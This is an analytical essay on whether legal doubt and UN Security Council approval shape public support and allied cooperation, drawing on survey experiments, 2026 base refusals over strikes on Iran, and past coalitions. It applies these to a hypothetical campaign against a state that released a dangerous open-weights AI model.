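Some scholars doubt that legal limits on force affect what states do. Michael Glennon, an American law professor, argued that states had broken the Charter's ban on force so often that it no longer worked as law. He counted 291 interstate conflicts between 1945 and 1999 that involved 126 of the UN's 189 members and killed more than 22 million people.

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue more broadly in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that states comply with a rule when it happens to match their interests, when they gain by coordinating or cooperating, or when a stronger state coerces them. They deny that law has the independent pull Franck described. On this view, A will act against R if it is strong enough and frightened enough, and its lawyers will find legal arguments to justify the action.

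Some European ministers made similar remarks in 2026. According to Shany and Cohen, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the strikes on Iran under international law would have "relatively little effect". Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, said the legality of the strikes was for lawyers to argue about.

Yet Belgium took the law seriously when its own money was at stake. Its prime minister objected to the loan backed by Russia's frozen reserves partly because of the legal risk. Belgium may have acted out of self-interest, but the risk existed only because courts might enforce the law. Glennon's figures show that the ban on force often fails, but not how many wars there would have been without it. And if states cooperate out of self-interest, as Goldsmith and Posner say, a clear rule still helps them see what counts as cheating.

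The sceptics' argument is most convincing for powerful states that believe their survival is at risk. It is weaker for B, which faces no special danger and can choose whether to get involved.

### What surveys show about UN approval

Most evidence on what the public believes comes from research on wars. Chapman and Reiter (2004) studied changes in American presidents' approval ratings during every militarised dispute between states from 1945 to 2001. When the Security Council supported a proposed use of force, approval rose by up to nine points more. The difference remained after they controlled for other factors, but the Council may still tend to support causes that are already popular.

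Experiments avoid this problem by randomly varying what people read. In *Social Cues*, Chu (2025) showed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans an invented news article about armed groups killing thousands of civilians. In every version, the US government wanted to intervene, but the positions of NATO and the Security Council varied. Approval of military action was 26.4 percentage points higher when only NATO supported it than when both bodies opposed it. Adding the Council's support raised approval by another 4.3 points, which could be chance. In a survey of 408 people that also tested Council support without NATO's, NATO's support raised approval by an average of 15.7 points and the Council's by 6.

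If legality were the main reason for public support, the Council's approval should have mattered more, since only the Council can authorise such a war. Chu concludes that people take cues from countries they identify with. He estimates that 6.7 points of NATO's 26.4-point effect on support came from beliefs about America's reputation, and only 1.5 from beliefs about whether the intervention followed humanitarian norms. Real polls fit this pattern fairly well. In the United States, 53% supported the Kosovo intervention, which had only NATO's approval, and 57% supported the Bosnia intervention, which had both NATO's and the Council's. Only 34% supported the 1994 intervention in Haiti, although the Council had approved it.

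In Japan, seeking UN approval seems to matter more than getting it. *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* (Tago, 2015) describes experiments that measured Japanese respondents' support for American military action in response to a dictator's mass killings or piracy. Support was about as high after a Russian or Chinese veto as after a successful vote, but it fell if the United States withdrew its draft resolution. The title of *An 'A' for Effort* (2013), by Tago and Maki Ikeda, refers to this credit for seeking approval.

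A veto by an ally can still reduce public support for enforcement. *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization* (Matsumura and Tago, 2019) found that British and French vetoes affected public support for American action because they were unexpected. A might therefore lose little support if Russia vetoed enforcement, but could lose much more if France did so to defend open models.

According to *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020), the United States often turns to NATO or presents an operation as a coalition when it cannot get the Council's backing. Tago found that adding coalition troops did little to raise Japanese support. Chu found that NATO's endorsement raised it, perhaps because an established organisation carries more weight than a list of participating countries. In Egypt, endorsement by NATO or the Council had no significant effect,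 but endorsement by the Arab League did. If this holds more widely, A would need endorsements from the organisations that each audience regards as its own.

Tago also reports that Council approval made military action seem more politically legitimate to Japanese respondents, but not more legal. Law can still affect public opinion. In a 2013 experiment by Geoffrey Wallace, Americans supported torture less when they learned that international law forbids it.

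None of these experiments involved AI. Their respondents considered using force to stop killings or piracy, where most people can picture the victims. Respondents considering R's case would have to judge a laboratory trial and a harm that had not happened, and A's measures would more likely be sanctions or hacking than an invasion. The studies also measured what people say about imaginary crises, which only roughly predicts what they would accept if sanctions raised their own prices. A more useful survey would describe R's trial and randomly vary the measure, the Council's vote and whether A lets its own companies publish similar models.

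## Would other states join without a clear legal ground?

State A needs practical help from other governments. It may want State B to freeze the reserves R keeps there, C to make a hosting company delete its copy of the weights, and others to share intelligence or let it use an airfield. A may be frightened enough to accept the legal risk, but B can usually stay out, and legal doubt gives it a reason, or at least an excuse, to do so.

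### How legal doubt reaches a government

B's main legal risk comes from Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which prohibits knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act. Misunderstanding the law is no defence, though B would be responsible only for what its help contributed. The International Law Commission also requires an intention to help, but many lawyers think knowledge is enough, since a government that lends a runway for a particular raid can hardly deny the purpose of its help.

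A state that lends its territory for an attack also risks legal responsibility and retaliation. Under the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory to commit aggression against a third. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) notes that opening a base may not count as aggression without deeper involvement. The target may strike the base anyway. In 2026 Iran declared every base of "hostile forces" in its region a legitimate target. The law of neutrality also bars a neutral state from letting either side operate from its territory, whichever side is in the right, as Völkerrechtsblog's *When Restraint Becomes Complicity* (2026) explains.

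Domestic rules make these risks harder for ministers to ignore. Britain's Ministerial Code requires ministers to comply with international law. Turkey's constitution lets parliament admit foreign troops only in cases that international law considers legitimate. Courts also intervene, though rarely. In 2004 Costa Rica's constitutional court ruled that the government's support for the invasion of Iraq was unconstitutional, and the government asked Washington to remove the country from its list of supporters. A year later a German court sided with an army major who had refused to work on software that he feared would support the same war. But German courts found no violation of international law when they considered the role of the Ramstein air base in American drone strikes in Yemen.

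Security Council approval also gives governments information about the state that asks for their help. In *Channels of Power* (2009), the political scientist Alexander Thompson argues that the Council's members have such different interests that their approval is evidence of limited aims, and that a leader with larger ambitions would prefer to avoid the Council. Erik Voeten, writing in the journal *International Organization* in 2005, puts less weight on the merits of the case. He thinks governments have an informal bargain in which the strongest state accepts some limits and the others cooperate in return, and that Council approval shows everyone that the bargain still holds.

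On either account, A would lose important evidence of its good faith by acting alone. R would say that A was using pathogens as a cover for protecting its own AI companies. If China and France, which both have developers of open models, voted with A in the Council, that would be strong evidence against R's claim.

### Britain's bases in 2026

In February 2026 the United States was considering an attack on Iran and needed British permission to use two bases, RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Britain refused. *The Times* reported that the government feared liability for knowingly assisting a wrongful act, according to Padgett's *UK refuses to let Trump use RAF bases to strike Iran*. President Trump then criticized Britain's plan to hand sovereignty over Diego Garcia to Mauritius.

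British media reported that the refusal rested on advice from the attorney general, Richard Hermer. According to Just Security, he probably also warned that lending the bases could itself amount to aggression. The government did not publish the advice, and ministers avoided saying whether the American and Israeli strikes were lawful. In his *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Parliament a political reason, saying that staying out had been "deliberate" because a negotiated settlement was the best way forward.

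After the strikes began on 28 February, Iran retaliated against Gulf states that had not attacked it, which gave Britain a different legal ground. In his *PM statement on Iran* (2026) on 1 March, Starmer let the United States use the bases for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers. He relied on the collective self-defence of allies who had asked for help. Orakhelashvili (2026) notes in *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that* that Britain told the UN it had requests from at least three Gulf states.

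The permission covered only missile facilities that had been used against regional allies not involved in the fighting from the outset, according to the published legal summary, which Rozenberg reprints. An American bomber from Fairford could therefore destroy a launcher that had fired at Dubai, but not one that threatened only Tel Aviv or an American warship. The campaign group Drone Wars (2026) dates the first B-1 bomber mission from Fairford to about 10 March. On 20 March the government extended the permission to sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026).

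Critics attacked the distinction from both sides. David Wolfson, the opposition's legal spokesman, argued that Britain and the United States were in the same legal position, so if the government could not join the strikes, it must think them unlawful and should say so. Völkerrechtsblog argues that a strike cannot be purely defensive if it is part of an unlawful war and uses the same infrastructure. Just Security finds the British reasoning sound in theory but notes that the same bases, commanders and intelligence served both purposes.

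Britain may also have had little ability to check whether the United States met its conditions. Human Rights Watch reports that the foreign secretary, asked whether Britain would approve targets and monitor each strike, referred to "longstanding operational arrangements". In Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026), a defence minister says that Britain considers the legality of its support case by case but does not comment on other countries' operations. If Britain did not review the targets, it relied largely on the United States to observe those conditions.

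The episode is still good evidence that legal advice affects what governments do. Britain refused to let an ally use two bases, then agreed less than two weeks after the refusal became public, once it had a legal ground it could defend. However, Iran's attacks had also put British people in danger, so the politics changed at the same time as the legal position.

### Spain, France and Canada

Spain refused to let the United States use its bases to attack Iran. Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026) reports that 15 American aircraft left the jointly run bases at Rota and Morón, at least seven of which landed at Ramstein in Germany. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told parliament that Spain had denied the bases to "this illegal war" and rejected every flight plan connected with it, including refuelling flights, according to The Aviationist (2026). Chatham House's *Sánchez’s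 principled stand against Trump matters. So does Merz’s silence* (2026) reports that Trump announced he would cut off all trade with Spain.

France gave some kinds of help and refused others. President Emmanuel Macron said that France could not approve strikes conducted outside international law, according to PBS. Perpigna Iban's *‘Caught unawares’* reports that France refused from the start to let American aircraft carrying military aid to Israel cross its airspace, but kept the refusal confidential until Trump complained on 30 March. France did let American support aircraft use its base at Istres, after receiving what the French military called "full guarantees" that they had no part in the strikes, according to AFP's *France to let US planes not involved in Iran strikes use air base* (2026).

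Canada supported the strikes on Iran while doubting that they were legal. Prime Minister Mark Carney said they appeared "inconsistent with international law" and that he took his position "with some regret", according to WBHM's *Carney says he backs strikes on Iran ‘with some regret’*. The United States had not asked Canada to take part, so Carney's support was only verbal. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) suggests that fear of Trump's tariffs and threats helps explain such statements.

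Other governments had reasons besides international law. Italy refused the use of its Sigonella base partly because Washington had not consulted it, and planned to seek parliament's authorisation for future requests, according to Rediff's *After Spain, Italy denies US aircraft access to military base* (2026). CFR attributes the European refusals to domestic scepticism about the war. Legal objections and domestic scepticism can both explain the refusals, since voters who dislike a war are more likely to care whether it is legal.

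Much of the American operation also continued despite the refusals. Germany let American forces use Ramstein, according to DW. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, counts about 50 American refuelling aircraft in the Azores, Britain and Germany, and thinks it highly likely that some of the bombs came from stocks at Ramstein. Hvylya, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, concludes that political dissent mostly did not restrict operations. Legal doubt seems to have mattered most where a government would have been visibly involved in the attack, and much less for fuel and supplies.

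### From Kuwait to Ukraine

The two wars against Iraq are the usual evidence that Security Council approval brings allies. In November 1990 the Council authorised force to free Kuwait by 12 votes to 2, with China abstaining. More than 30 countries sent forces, including Egypt and Syria, and allies paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the war cost the United States. In 2003 the United States and Britain could not get a new resolution. The White House listed almost 50 supporters, but nearly all the invading troops came from the United States, Britain, Australia and Poland.

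| Action | Council approval | Took part | Refused or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| War to free Kuwait, 1991 | Yes | More than 30 countries | Jordan and Yemen, among others |
| Bombing of Yugoslavia, 1999 | No | NATO, though not every member sent aircraft | Austria refused overflight |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Disputed | Four main troop contributors | Turkey refused a northern front; Austria refused transit; Canada, France and Germany did not join |
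| Sanctions on Russia, since 2022 | No | About 40 governments | China, India, Brazil, Turkey and most of Africa |
| Strikes on Iran, 2026 | No | United States and Israel | Spain refused bases and airspace; Britain refused bases at first |

Turkey offers the closest comparison, because the United States asked it for similar help against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. In January 1991 its parliament let American aircraft bomb Iraq from the Incirlik base. On 1 March 2003 it voted on admitting about 62,000 American soldiers for an invasion from the north. The motion received 264 votes in favour and 250 against, but 19 abstentions left it three votes short of the required majority. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer had argued that a further Security Council resolution was necessary. But most Turks opposed the war, and the government feared that it would strengthen Kurdish separatism.

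The two wars differed in more than their legal basis. In 1990 Iraq had annexed a neighbour, but in 2003 it had not recently attacked anyone. The United States also paid for support in the first war, forgiving about $7 billion of Egyptian debt, and cut aid to Yemen, which had voted against the resolution.

India's response to the Iraq war shows how hard it is to tell a legal reason from an excuse. In July 2003 India declined to send a division to help stabilise Iraq, but said it could consider doing so under an explicit UN mandate. The UN Security Council authorised a multinational force that October, and India still sent no troops.

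The Kosovo campaign suggests that governments will join without Security Council authorization if another body they trust approves. All 19 NATO members agreed to the bombing, and most contributed aircraft. Bulgaria and Romania, which were not yet members, opened their airspace. But doubts about legality affected the debate. When Germany's parliament approved participation in October 1998, by 500 votes to 62, Foreign Minister Klaus Kinkel told members that the decision must not become a precedent. NATO governments also faced a conflict on their own continent, with refugees arriving in neighbouring countries. The release of a model that might one day help someone make a pathogen would create far less pressure to act.

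The sanctions on Russia are the strongest counterexample, because they cost the participants a lot of money and had no Security Council mandate. Switzerland adopted the EU's measures despite its neutrality. Singapore, which rarely imposes sanctions without the Council, restricted exports and some banking. New Zealand had to pass a new law first, because its existing law covered only Council-ordered sanctions.

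In the General Assembly, 141 states voted to demand Russia's withdrawal, but only about 40 imposed sanctions. Brazil and Turkey were among the roughly one hundred that supported the demand without joining the measures against Russia. Russia's breach was about as clear as breaches get, so A should expect a smaller coalition against R, whose breach lawyers would dispute. A pandemic that reached many countries at once might be an exception.

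### Do institutions hold sanctions together?

Sanctions, unlike a single raid, require a coalition that lasts, but each participant loses trade every month and can gain by quietly resuming it.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin studied 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945. She found that states cooperated more when an international institution had called for the sanctions and when the leading state bore substantial costs. An institution can link sanctions to other benefits that members want to keep, and a leader that bears high costs is less likely to abandon its partners. During the Falklands war in 1982, for example, the European Community banned imports from Argentina to support Britain. The dispute became entangled with talks on farm prices and Britain's budget payments, and Italy and Ireland stopped taking part in May while the others continued.

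Several studies had found that states imposing sanctions alone succeeded more often than coalitions. Daniel Drezner argued in 2000 that coalitions without the support of an international organisation fail because their members backslide. In *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009), Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used a much larger dataset, covering 888 threatened or actual sanctions between 1971 and 2000, and found that joint sanctions succeeded more often. An institution's involvement and the number of issues in dispute were among the factors that best explained success.

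This does not prove that institutions cause the success. They tend to endorse measures that many members already want, and those coalitions would probably hold together better anyway. The studies also count many kinds of institution, so the results do not show that the Security Council in particular is necessary. The lesson for A is to bring in B through a body whose other benefits B values, and to accept visible burdens itself. If A restricted open models at home before asking others to sanction R, it would take on some of those burdens in advance.

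### A coalition built on existing powers

The Proliferation Security Initiative shows how a leader can gather partners without asking them to accept a new legal theory. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. They could lawfully board it because it flew no flag. But no rule prohibited Yemen from buying the missiles, and the United States let the ship continue. In May 2003 President George W. Bush launched the initiative with 11 founding participants.

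The members promise to use their existing powers to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. They can search ships in their own ports, ships that fly their own flag, and aircraft that land on their territory. The founding principles commit them to act consistently with national and international law. The initiative has no treaty and gives nobody a new right to board foreign ships on the high seas.

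Where existing law did not let it board a ship, the United States asked for consent. It signed boarding agreements with countries such as Liberia and Panama, where many shipowners register their vessels. If Liberia does not answer a request to board a ship within two hours, the United States may go ahead. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where officials removed parts for Libya's uranium centrifuges.

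More than 100 states have endorsed the initiative. South Korea hesitated for years before joining in 2009, the day after a North Korean nuclear test. China, India and Indonesia have stayed out, partly because they doubted that all the interceptions would be lawful. The size of the membership is somewhat weaker evidence for A than it looks, because joining is easy and commits a state to no particular action. Governments also keep many interceptions secret, so outsiders cannot measure how much the initiative has prevented.

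A similar group for weights could ask each member to act against hosting companies on its own territory, under its own law. B would then not need to argue that R had done anything wrong, and nobody would have to break into a foreign server. But stopping a ship stops its cargo, while removing one copy of the weights leaves every other copy usable, so the group would slow down casual users more than determined ones. The initiative's growth was also helped by existing agreement among most governments that private groups should not have weapons of mass destruction, and governments do not yet agree that any open model should be illegal.

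### What governments want from open models

On 24 November 2026 a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. TASS, the Russian state news agency, listed Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among those in favour. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

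The resolution concerns the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that the UN General Assembly set up through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), it opposes control of AI by a few companies and countries and calls for wider access for developing countries. It excludes military uses. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western states mainly resisted technology sharing and development aid. That is Russia's account, and some governments may simply have objected to the sponsors. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti notes that 140 states had backed a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation in 2024, which suggests that technology sharing has more support among governments than Russia does.

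A government can support the resolution because it wants access to AI and still oppose publishing a model that helps people make viruses. But A would need many of the 79 governments to join sanctions or block hosting companies.

The United States could support action against one dangerous model, but a general campaign against open models would be awkward for it. Its AI Action Plan describes open models as having geostrategic value and leaves the decision to release a model to its developer. The United States would also be wary of a campaign run through the UN, because it strongly objected when the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

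China promotes open models abroad, but its regulators also recognise the danger of misuse, and its AI safety framework of September 2025 covers risks from open models. China might join a narrow measure on pathogens if it had helped to design the test, but it would be very unlikely to join one that the United States could later use against Chinese companies.

The EU's AI Act could already apply to R's model. The Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork unless the model poses a "systemic risk". In that case, the developer must assess and reduce the danger, and the European Commission can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. An EU member could therefore help A by enforcing existing law. Enforcing it would not establish that R broke an international obligation, and it could not remove copies outside the EU.

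Countries that build on other people's open models have the most to lose from sanctions. Singapore's national AI programme based a 2025 version of its South-East Asian language system on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and researchers in Abu Dhabi built a reasoning model on Qwen the same year. A government in that position would worry that sanctions on a publisher could cut it off from updates, even if its own model had nothing to do with biology.

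### Whom A could persuade, and when

Between Day 0 and Day 30, A could probably persuade close allies to criticise R, restrict their own research links and ask for independent tests, but few would freeze R's reserves over a forecast. R's own trial data would persuade them more than a legal theory, although allies with strict legal advisers would still ask for one.

Other states may be reluctant to share even intelligence with A if A plans to use it for sabotage. Human Rights Watch cites reports that Britain paused some intelligence-sharing on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean in late 2025 because it feared the United States would use the information for unlawful strikes. B might likewise give A its health data but withhold the location of R's servers.

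A might also ask B to let it launch a hacking operation from computers there. Article 16 would apply much as it does to the use of an airfield. The rule on lending territory for aggression would matter only if the operation was grave enough to count as aggression, and deleting files almost certainly is not. R might still retaliate against B's networks. If A planned an air strike on R's laboratory, more governments would probably answer as Spain did, because R would not have attacked anyone and A could not offer them the legal ground that Britain used on 1 March.

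After Day 90, when nobody could stop the release any more, many more governments would help, especially if the disease had spread and they had their own patients. Some of the measures A wanted, such as tracing the group or blocking the files at home, would also need no finding against R.
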